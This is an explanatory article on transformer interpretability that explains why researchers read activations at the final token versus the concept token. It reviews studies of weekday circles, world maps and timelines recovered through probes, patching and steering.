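# Token position and where geometric structure appears in transformer activations

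## What an activation at a token position is, and why the final token is usually read

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, converts text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and computes with them to predict how the text goes on. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found that these vectors often form regular shapes, which they call geometric structure. For instance, the days of the week may lie on a circle, or cities roughly where they would be on a map. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every small piece of the text at every stage of processing, so a claim about a shape refers to the vectors for the particular pieces of text the researchers looked at.

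### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied a circle of weekdays using the prompt "Two days from Monday is", preceded by a short sentence introducing the task. The prompt is simple enough to trace through a model by hand.

The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that each of the five words is one token. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, its embedding, and sends the five vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then processes each token's vector by itself. Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output:

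new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives equations in which the MLP's input is the old vector plus the attention output, so the MLP can immediately use what attention has just added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added at that token. Its value at one token after one layer is an activation. What a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues believe that the stream at one token often reserves room for information about other tokens, so the activation at "is" may represent something other than the word "is".

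Only attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains many attention heads, which work in parallel. For a given token, each head assigns a weight to every token it may draw on, with the weights summing to one, and computes the weighted sum of transformed versions of those tokens' vectors. The causal mask limits each token to drawing on itself and the tokens before it, because the model writes from left to right and later tokens do not exist yet. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the model turns scores into weights, so their weights are exactly zero. For the five tokens of the example, the mask works as follows:

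| Token | Tokens it can draw on | Token the model should predict there |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | days |
| days | Two, days | from |
| from | Two, days, from | Monday |
| Monday | Two, days, from, Monday | is |
| is | all five | the answer, Wednesday |

It follows that the vector at "Monday" is the same whether the next word is "is" or "was".

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* plots activations from two models, including LLaMa-7B. LLaMa-7B has 32 layers, so a 12-token prompt produces 12 × 32 = 384 activations. A researcher could look for a circle or a map in any of them, but reading only the final token reduces the number to 32, one per layer.

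### Why researchers read the final token

The usual justification for reading the final token is that, because of the causal mask, it is the only token that can draw on the whole prompt, so its vector is taken to represent the whole prompt. *WPN* (2024), a paper on making language models forget selected material, holds that "only the last token contains the information of the entire sentence". According to *Causal2Vec* (2025), which adapts language models to produce one vector per text for search and similar uses, reading the last token is the most widely adopted method for models with a causal mask, for the same reason.

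Another reason to read the final token is that the model uses its vector to predict the next token. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It does not use the other tokens' vectors in this step. The final token is also convenient because it gives one vector per prompt, whatever the prompt's length, which makes prompts easy to compare. Averaging over all tokens, or pooling, would also do this.

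The model does produce its answer at the final token, but it may represent Monday at another token, whose vector the final token can draw on in every layer. The convenience of reading the final token is not evidence about the model. The case for reading it therefore depends mostly on the claim that the final token holds the whole prompt because it can attend to the whole prompt.

### Whether the final token holds what it can reach

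Before the first layer, the vector at "is" contains the embedding of the word "is" and, in some models, a marker of its position. It is identical in "Two days from Monday is" and "Two days from Friday is". Information about the weekday can reach it only through attention, and each layer's attention operates on the previous layer's output. If the model needs six layers to compute something at "Monday", attention can copy the result to "is" in the seventh layer at the earliest. The final position can attend to every earlier token, but at a given layer its vector contains only the information about them that attention heads have copied there so far, along with what the MLPs have computed from it.

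However, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely receive different final-token vectors. They treat the distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of landing in. To rule out the first case, they need only one setting of the weights that separates the prompts, such as one where a head at the final token attends almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ. The result still holds after training by gradient descent. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no two with the same final-token vector. They conclude that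 when a method fails to find some information in the final vector, the information is still there.

The final token's vector identifies the prompt, but that does not mean any particular fact about the prompt is easy to read from it. The theorem counts two vectors as different however small the gap between them, and the gap can be small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair lay 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. The theorem also does not imply anything about how the vectors are arranged. A circle of weekdays requires the Monday prompts to lie together, with the Tuesday prompts next to them, and vectors can all be distinct without any such order. The algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues use to recover a prompt needs the vectors at all positions. It goes through the text from left to right, tries candidate tokens at each position, and keeps the one that reproduces the vector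 observed there. It recovered every token of 100 test prompts in GPT-2 Small. Recovery from the final vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at every position.

The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas actual models compute with rounded ones, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats. Rounding matters because two final-token vectors can be extremely close. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues compared a long sequence with the same sequence plus one repetition of its last token. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the two final-token vectors come arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, strings of repeated digits brought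 the difference near the limit of numerical precision at about 50 tokens. The two theorems are compatible because vectors can approach each other without ever coinciding, but rounding can make them identical. For ordinary text the danger seems slight, as the later tests by Nikolaou and colleagues found no coinciding vectors even in models with weights compressed to four bits.

Barbero and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how strongly the final vector can respond to a change in one input token. The limit adds up all the routes by which information can travel from that token to the last, layer by layer, with each route counted in proportion to the attention weights along it. With two layers, "Two" has five routes to "is", while "Monday" has only two, because it can make the jump in either the first layer or the second. Early tokens have the advantage of more routes, but trained models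 plausibly learn to favour recent tokens, and *Causal2Vec* cites studies in which the last token's vector depended heavily on tokens near the end. The limit does not measure how much a particular model copies, and its derivation assumes for simplicity that attention weights do not depend on the input. It does show that the final vector can have access to the whole prompt and still be much more sensitive to some parts than to others.

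What a model copies depends on what training rewards. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) divided the training signal that shapes the vector at a position into three components. The first comes from predicting the next token. The second, pre-caching, comes from later predictions that use the position through attention. The third, circuit sharing, arises because the model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation learned for one position also runs at others. They tested this on OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Those moves determine the whole board, and the model could attend to all of them. Even so, the vectors represented the squares that affect the next legal move better than the squares that do not.

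For "Two days from Monday is", we should therefore expect the activation at the final token to encode the answer, and to encode "Monday" only as far as that helps produce the answer. It is harder to predict whether the model also computes features at "Monday" for use at later tokens, which is called pre-caching. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little pre-caching in small language models such as GPT-2. The features most useful for predicting the next token seemed to be useful for later tokens too.

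The blog post *interpreting GPT* gives a small example from GPT-2 of the delay between when attention can reach a word and when that word shows up in the activation. The prompt repeats a phrase about the word "plasma" and stops where "plasma" should come again. The post converts the activation at each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. At the final position, "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few of the 48 layers, although attention could reach the earlier "plasma" from the start. The word might have been present sooner in a form that this conversion misses, and every method of reading activations has this difficulty.

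### What the methods can show about a position

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of activations, say those at the weekday token across many prompts, and finds the directions along which they vary most. Most published pictures of circles and maps are plots of the first two or three of these directions. PCA uses no labels, so if the days appear in the right order, the plot wasn't fitted to produce that order. But, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* points out, PCA captures only linear relations and assumes that large variation is meaningful. At the final token, differences in wording or in the upcoming answer may dominate, so a weekday circle could lie in directions along which the activations vary less, and the plot would miss it.

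A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's entries that researchers fit to predict a label, such as the latitude of a city. If it predicts well on examples it was not fitted to, the information is present at that token and layer in a form that is easy to extract, though the model may not use it. For example, Engels and colleagues mention earlier work by Hanna and colleagues, who found the numbers from 0 to 100 on a U-shaped curve inside GPT-2 but showed that the curve had no causal role. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a non-linear form.

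Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information at a token position. Researchers run the model on "Two days from Friday is", record the activation at "Friday" in some layer, and insert it at "Monday" in the same layer while the model runs on "Two days from Monday is". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the model relies on the activation at that position and layer. Replacing the entire vector does not show which part of it mattered, so some researchers replace only the part that contains the geometric structure. If a patch has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the position lacks the information, because the information may already have moved to another token or the model may compute the answer from a second copy.

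Steering doesn't require a second run. Researchers add a chosen vector to an activation, or move the activation along a shape they have fitted, and observe the output. If a step around the circle moves the answer by one day, the arrangement itself matters to the computation, which can't be established with a plot or a probe. Large steps are less informative because they can create activations that no real text produces.

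### Three kinds of read position

The concept token is the one that names the value under study. In a prompt containing both "Two" and "Monday", it is "Monday" when the study is about weekdays and "Two" when it is about numbers. If a name spans several tokens, researchers use the last one, because the activation at "New" in "New York" cannot contain information from "York", which comes later. The embedding of a one-token name already identifies the concept before any layer has run, so a probe should be expected to succeed at that token. The arrangement of the values relative to each other still needs explaining.

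Intermediate positions lie between the concept token and the final token. "Monday" has none here, because "is" follows directly, but "Two" has three: "days", "from" and "Monday". In longer texts, commas and full stops often occupy these positions. A comma does not name the concept and need not produce the answer. If researchers find the concept's geometry there, attention must have carried the information to it, either because later positions use it or as a by-product of weights that the model applies at every position.

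Information about an earlier concept reaches the final token only through attention, as it does at other later tokens, but the model also has to predict the answer there. A shape at this position may therefore represent either the concept in the prompt or the answer, and the two are easy to confuse when both are weekdays. In some experiments the prompt ends on the concept's name, so the concept token is also the final token. A circle found there doesn't show whether one would also appear at the end of a longer prompt.

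## Maps of places and dates at the last token of a name

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave language models the names of places, people and works, and recovered a rough world map and a timeline from the activations. Nearly all their inputs end with the name, so the concept token is also the final token. Because of the causal mask, the results also hold for the concept token in any longer text that begins with the same input, but not for the final token of that text.

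### Reading coordinates from a name

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets. Three contain places: 39,585 from around the world, 29,997 from the United States and 19,838 from New York City. The others contain 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 New York Times headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name through the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at the name's last token after every layer.

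About a quarter of the places in the world dataset had a state or province at the end of the name, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so the last token named the state instead of the county. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County". Attention can still carry information from "Iowa" forward to "County", so the probe's success on these places may come partly from the state or province name.

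For each layer, the activations form a matrix A with one row per name, and the true coordinates or dates form a matrix Y. The probe is a matrix of weights W, and AW is its prediction. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², which gives W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which matters because the probe has thousands of them per coordinate and could otherwise memorise its examples. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty, λ. The score is R² on names that the probe was not fitted to: 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. At 60% of the way through the layers, the linear probes scored as follows:

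| Model | World | USA | New York City | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Scores rise smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off. They are lowest for New York City, probably because few texts mention its individual schools and bus depots. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raises scores only slightly (from 0.911 to 0.926 for the world map in the largest model), so a linear probe can recover most of whatever location information the activation contains.

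Asking for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name, or saying first that it is in the United States, made almost no difference to the scores. Ten random tokens in front of the name lowered them by a surprising amount, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. The model seems to represent a place's location at its name even when the prompt contains no request for it. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this, since the text up to that point doesn't determine which question will follow. This result looks like pre-caching, but it isn't a clean example, because a comma and a country often follow a place name and the location helps to predict those too.

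They compared two read positions only for headlines, probing both the last token and a full stop added after it. The full stop gave notably better predictions, which they attribute to full stops holding some summary of the sentence they end. This is early evidence that a token which names nothing can be a better place to read than the last word. But a headline's date depends on the whole event, while its last word may be "Hajj", which occurs every year. The full stop also has the same embedding after every headline, so activations there contain less irrelevant variation. The headline result gives little reason to expect a full stop to do better for a name like "Space Needle", because the last token already completes the name.

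A probe can score well even if the model has no map. Suppose the model only represented which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could assign each direction the right latitude and longitude and produce a decent map that the model does not have. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe and then predicted the locations of places in that country. Their error measure is the share of other places whose predictions land closer to the true location than the prediction for the place itself, so guessing at random gives 0.5. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put left-out countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119). They call this weak evidence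 that the model has the layout itself, and say that a hierarchy of regions larger and smaller than countries could produce the same result.

### Why the name's last token comes first

Many names span several tokens, and a model may be unable to identify the name until the last one. In "Space Needle", the text after "Space" could still turn out to be "Jam" or "Station", so the model has no basis at that token for adding anything about Seattle. "Needle" is the first position where it can combine the whole name. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, but they also give an exception. After "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower, two tokens before the name ends.

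Intervention experiments on factual recall support the argument. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. They first ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the activations. They then reran it with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which made "Seattle" less likely. They repeated the noisy run while restoring a single saved activation, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the MLPs. Restoring their output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with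 1.6 for attention.

Activations at the prompt's final token also had strong effects in the last layers, as expected. The new finding was the effect at the subject's last token in the middle layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In GPT-J, attention at the subject's last token also mattered in the very first layers, probably because it was grouping the pieces of the name.

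Restoring an activation shows that it is enough to recover part of the answer, but not at which layers the information leaves the name. To test this, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, prevented the final token from attending to chosen tokens over a few neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by" in "Beats Music is owned by", reduced it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The final token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

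By the time of that transfer, the name's last token has accumulated a lot of information about the subject. Geva and colleagues converted activations into ranked lists of words and measured what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the end of "Iron Man", the list for GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share approached 50% at the subject's last token in the upper layers. It was much lower at the subject's first token, at the token right after the subject, and at the final token. The subject's embeddings don't explain the high share, since even the best of them averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2. The low share at the final token is partly due to the method, because the top words there are mostly candidates for the next word. The comparison with the token right after the subject is more informative, because that token could already have copied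 everything from the name and apparently had not.

None of these experiments tested for a map. Gurnee and Tegmark suppose that the components that recall facts also build the representations of place and time. Consistent with this, their probes improve over the same early and middle layers in which facts accumulate at the name. But a model can represent a location correctly at the name and still give a wrong answer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, identified attention heads in GPT-2 that move information from the subject to the final token. When the model gave a false answer, such a head was missing from the part of the network they had isolated, or it moved the wrong information. In such a case, a researcher who reads activations only at the final token could conclude that the model lacks information that it represents well a few tokens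 earlier.

### What happens to the name's own tokens

As the activation at the last token of a name gains information about the thing named, it loses information about the name's spelling. Feucht and colleagues showed this by training linear probes to identify nearby tokens from a single activation. They trained a separate probe for every layer of Llama-2-7B and for each of five offsets: three, two or one tokens back, the token itself, and the next one. For example, at "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probe for one token back should output "Star".

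Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on the last tokens of 5,063 subjects from prompts that the model completed correctly. In the early layers, accuracy dropped sharply for both the last token and the tokens before it. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names, and absent at other tokens in the same prompts. For single-token subjects, which have nothing to combine, the probe for the previous token was right nearly 100% of the time. The same drop appeared in Llama-3-8B. It also appeared in Llama-2-7B at the ends of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern". They suggest that the model overwrites information about the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole.

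Feucht and colleagues call this drop in probe accuracy erasure, but a linear probe can't show that the information is gone. Given the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, information about the individual tokens may remain in a form these probes cannot read. The drop is also unreliable for recognising names. Feucht and colleagues used it to search Wikipedia articles for sequences that the model treats as units. Multi-token words and names made up 44.9% of the sequences they found in Llama-2-7B, but only 5% in Llama-3-8B. In both models, the search missed nearly all the names in the text.

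The drop mostly helps someone looking for a map, because differences in spelling should distort it less. But those differences still show up in some cases. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest pattern for US states in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, separated two-token names such as "West Virginia" and "New York" from the rest. They left this pattern out of their maps. The same model splits years into single digits, and 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations because they end in the same two digits.

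The last token of a name is the first place where the whole concept is available, but later tokens can hold it too. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) split 500 words into two tokens each, such as "air" and "port", and told the model to remember the concept before continuing the prompt with an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. From a weighted average of activations in that sentence, they could identify the right word among the 500 in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The instruction to remember presumably helped, and recognising a concept is easier than recovering how hundreds of concepts are arranged.

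### Curves, and where they come from

A probe for latitude or release date finds one direction in activation space for each number it predicts. If the dates lie on a curve, the probe captures only the curve's projection onto that direction. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) used two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets to recover the curve itself. After filtering, the datasets contained 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Like Gurnee and Tegmark, Modell used activations at the last token, but only from Llama 2-7B.

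His method, the Manifold Probe, does not fix in advance what to predict. For an activation x and a date z, it looks for a function f of the date and weights w and b that make the sum of

(f(z) − w·x − b)²

over all works as small as possible, with penalties on large weights and on functions that wiggle. It also requires f to have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly. It then searches for a second function uncorrelated with the first, a third, and so on. For each function fₖ it estimates the direction uₖ in which activations move as the function changes. Together these give the representation manifold:

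φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

The timeline bends through several dimensions because the activations linearly encode several functions of the date. If they encoded only the date itself, φ would be a straight line. The first function Modell found was very close to the date, but several others were also predictable. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, individual functions pick out single decades. For places, where the manifold is a curved sheet, many functions pick out single states. Predictability rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off, as Gurnee and Tegmark's scores do.

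Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation for such shapes, based on how often words appear near each other. They start from word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one vector based on these counts. What matters for a pair of words i and j is approximately

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of finding each of them at all. For months, this quantity depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are. If we write it in a table with one row and one column per month, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves, and the word vectors take their coordinates from these waves, with the slowest waves the largest. One sine and one cosine that each complete a single cycle per year put the months on a circle, much as other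 researchers have found for weekdays. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. For US states, the largest components vary slowly across the map.

The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a coordinate from a curved shape. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates the coordinate, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the probe uses more components. When they removed all the information about months appearing near other months, the months still formed a circle, because words like "ski" link the winter months.

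They prove all this for word embeddings and then check that activations in Gemma 2 2B look similar. They don't discuss token positions, but the theory fairly clearly implies where the geometry should appear. A word embedding contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, so if word statistics produce the geometry, it should appear at the concept token even without a question in the prompt. For one-token names, it should be there to some extent before the first layer. Gurnee and Tegmark's prompt experiments agree with this. A name of several tokens has no embedding of its own, so the model has to assemble one at the last token, which would explain why their scores rise over many layers. The theory gives no reason to expect a map at a later comma or at the final token, unless attention copies it there.

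Karkada and colleagues could not test this last point, because their prompts ended in the concept itself, as in "The month of the year is January". They found that context can improve the shape. "May" is also a verb, and its word embedding was distorted enough that they excluded it when computing the circle. The arrangement of the months in Gemma became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made the meaning clear.

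### Whether the model uses the map

If word statistics alone can produce a map, the model may not use it, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. For evidence of use, they looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. In Llama-2-7B they found one in layer 19 whose activity correlated with release dates at 0.77. They gave the model prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", held the neuron at a series of fixed values, and saw the predicted decade change. Nine other neurons from the same layer served as a comparison. Switching off a neuron that tracks location worsened the model's predictions most where the next word was a climate type or "Europe".

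The neurons clearly affect predictions about time and place, but one neuron is only a small part of a map. Gurnee and Tegmark also held the time neuron fixed at every token, so the change in the answer could have come entirely from the final token. The experiment therefore cannot show that the model uses the timeline encoded at the title.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on spatial representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. This affected how well the models predicted words and performed a task that requires geographical knowledge. DeBERTa lets tokens draw on later text as well as earlier text, so the argument for the last token of a name does not directly apply to it. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) studied spatial reasoning in models including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reached a more guarded conclusion. Patching middle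 layers reliably shifted the answers, but probes reached an R² of only 0.37 to 0.40, and the representations were fragile and had a weak influence on decisions. Its tasks involve working out spatial relations, which is harder than recalling where a known city is, so the low scores don't contradict the maps of Gurnee and Tegmark.

Modell's steering experiment is the most informative about position, because he changed the activation only at the title's last token. He took 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and put each title in a prompt that leads up to its release year. He added 100 × φ(z), where z was a target year, to the last token's activation at one layer at a time, and measured how likely the model was to give a year within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. It was much less effective after layer 15 and had no effect from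 layer 20 on.

The timeline is just as readable at the title in those later layers. Changing it probably no longer matters because the model has already copied the relevant information to the final token, which fits what Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-J. A researcher who studied only layer 25 would find a good timeline at the title, see that steering it had no effect, and could wrongly conclude that the model never used it.

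The successful steering had a modest effect that depended strongly on the target year. Multiplying by 100 could also create activations that no real text would produce. However, the model still completed the prompt with a year about as often as before, except for targets in the 1950s. Modell did not steer along the map of places, so for Llama 2 the causal evidence at the last token of a name covers dates but not locations.

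## The circle of weekdays at the day's own token and at the final token

In weekday arithmetic, the concept token and the final token are different, whereas they were usually the same in the studies of maps and timelines. In "Two days from Monday is", the model receives one day at "Monday" and must produce another, Wednesday, at "is". Researchers have reported a circle of weekdays at both kinds of token, but the two circles represent different days and matter at different layers.

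### A circle found without choosing a token

Engels and colleagues first found the circle without any arithmetic prompt. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of vectors from a large dictionary and are trained to keep the sum accurate and the number of vectors small. If a model places the weekdays on a circle, two dictionary vectors could cover the circle's plane, but almost every day would then require both. Training therefore favours learning many vectors that point at different parts of the circle and using one at a time. Neighbouring vectors are similar, so linking every pair of dictionary vectors whose similarity exceeds some threshold should put the whole circle in one cluster.

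The activations were rebuilt from each cluster's vectors alone and then analyzed with PCA. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles of weekdays and months. The first principal component mostly measured how strongly the cluster was active, and the circle lay in the second and third, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

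Anyone who looks at a thousand plots will find a few nice shapes by chance, so Engels and colleagues defined two scores to test whether a two-dimensional shape is more than a pair of one-dimensional features. The first is the mutual information between the two coordinates (how much knowing one reveals about the other), measured at the rotation that makes it smallest. If it is near zero, the shape splits into two independent features. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. A high share suggests two features that are rarely active together. A circle has high mutual information and a low share. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the circles of weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined.

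This search did not single out a token position for reading activations. But the plots label each point with the token it came from, and the tokens in the weekday circle are the names of days.

### Changing the day at its own token

To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 weekday prompts, one for each combination of seven days and seven durations, and 144 month prompts in the same way. A typical one is "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the valid ones:

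| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers on the two tasks. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do either task, so a circle at the day's token is not evidence that the model can calculate with it. This would be expected if the circle comes from how often day names occur near each other in text. The two larger models failed at the same problem when it was written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

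In Mistral and Llama, the circle appeared in the top two principal components at the day token in many layers. Engels and colleagues then fitted what they call a circular probe. At each layer, they reduced the activation at the day token to its first five principal components, z, and chose the matrix P that minimises the sum over all prompts of

‖Pz − (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))‖²

where a is the number of the day. The probe thus assigns each activation a point in a plane, as close as possible to that day's place on a perfect circle. For months, 12 replaces 7.

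To change Monday to Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. They calculated Friday's point from the formula, not from a run on a Friday prompt. If the model then gives the answer for Friday, the activation's two coordinates in the plane are enough to specify the day. They repeated this for every prompt and each of the other days or months, and measured how the original answer's score changed relative to the new answer's.

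In early layers, the intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a Friday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing only the first five principal components. Tests with points inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral showed that the answer depended mainly on the angle. The circle from the autoencoder worked too. In layer 8, the average score difference was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the probe fitted to the prompts (lower is better). In layer 6, without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, whereas the probe had no effect. The autoencoder's plane, which came from ordinary text, is therefore at least close to one that the model uses during arithmetic.

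The effect fades at layers 15 to 17. Further patching experiments showed that the model copies the day to the final token in these layers, so a change at "Monday" in a later layer is too late to affect the output. Release dates in Llama-2 showed the same pattern at the last token of a title.

These experiments establish that later layers identify the day by its position on the circle, but not that the model calculates by moving around it. A lookup table with an entry for each of the seven points, and no information about their order, would respond to the same swaps.

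### Where in the text the ring appears

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) maps the weekday ring by layer and read position. It mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

The excerpts of ordinary text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. At each position, the subspace that best separates the seven days was estimated from some excerpts and then used to identify the day in new ones. At the day's own token, accuracy was almost perfect from the earliest layers. At the tokens after it, accuracy was near chance except in a few scattered layers. In layer 28, the ring at later tokens had about a tenth of its radius at the day token.

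They fitted a new subspace at every position, so the ring hasn't just moved to a different plane. By the injectivity theorem, the activations at later tokens still contain the day in principle, but in a form that this method mostly misses. Anyone who looked only at the last token of an ordinary sentence would hardly see a ring. That is unsurprising, since most words that follow "Monday" on a web page have little to do with which day it was.

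Arithmetic prompts are different, because the model has to name a day at the end. Gupta and colleagues used "Q: What day is two days after Monday? A:", where two tokens separate "Monday" from the final colon. They measured how well they could identify the day at both places, and how often steering along the ring produced the intended answer. At the colon, the relevant ring is one of answers, so "Wednesday" is the day to look for:

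| | At "Monday" | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the day | 1.000 from layer 2 | 0.122 at layer 2; not above 0.80 until layer 18 |
| Steering the answer | About 0.7 through layer 14; zero by layer 22 | Zero until layer 18; 0.83 by layer 31 |

Chance accuracy for identifying the day is 1/7 (0.143), so at layer 2 the day cannot be identified from the colon any better than by chance. By layer 22 this has reversed, and steering works only at the colon. The change happens in roughly the layers where Engels and colleagues saw information about the day move to the final token.

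With these prompts, a study restricted to the final token would therefore report that the weekday structure arises more than halfway through the network, although the day token has had it from the start. Both observations would be correct, but the first concerns the day in the answer and the second concerns the day in the question.

### Smooth change at the end, steps at the start

The choice of token and layer also matters for a more basic question, whether the stretches of the ring between the days mean anything. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used the same arithmetic prompts before Gupta and colleagues did. They worked only at the final token, in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, and say they chose a late layer to be sure the model had finished forming the geometry.

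Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the 49 prompts by answer, so that "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count as Wednesday, and computed the centroid of each group. Every group contains each starting day exactly once, so the starting day largely averages out and the seven centroids describe the answer. The centroids lie on a loop in calendar order, and the researchers drew a smooth closed curve through them.

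They made a second curve from the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the seven days, with an eighth number for everything else. These sets of probabilities also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to its neighbours. To compare two sets p and q, they used the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

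The distance between two weekdays along the curve of activations correlated at 0.99 with the distance between them along the curve of outputs. For months, the correlation was 0.89. Straight-line distances between the activations correlated less strongly with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

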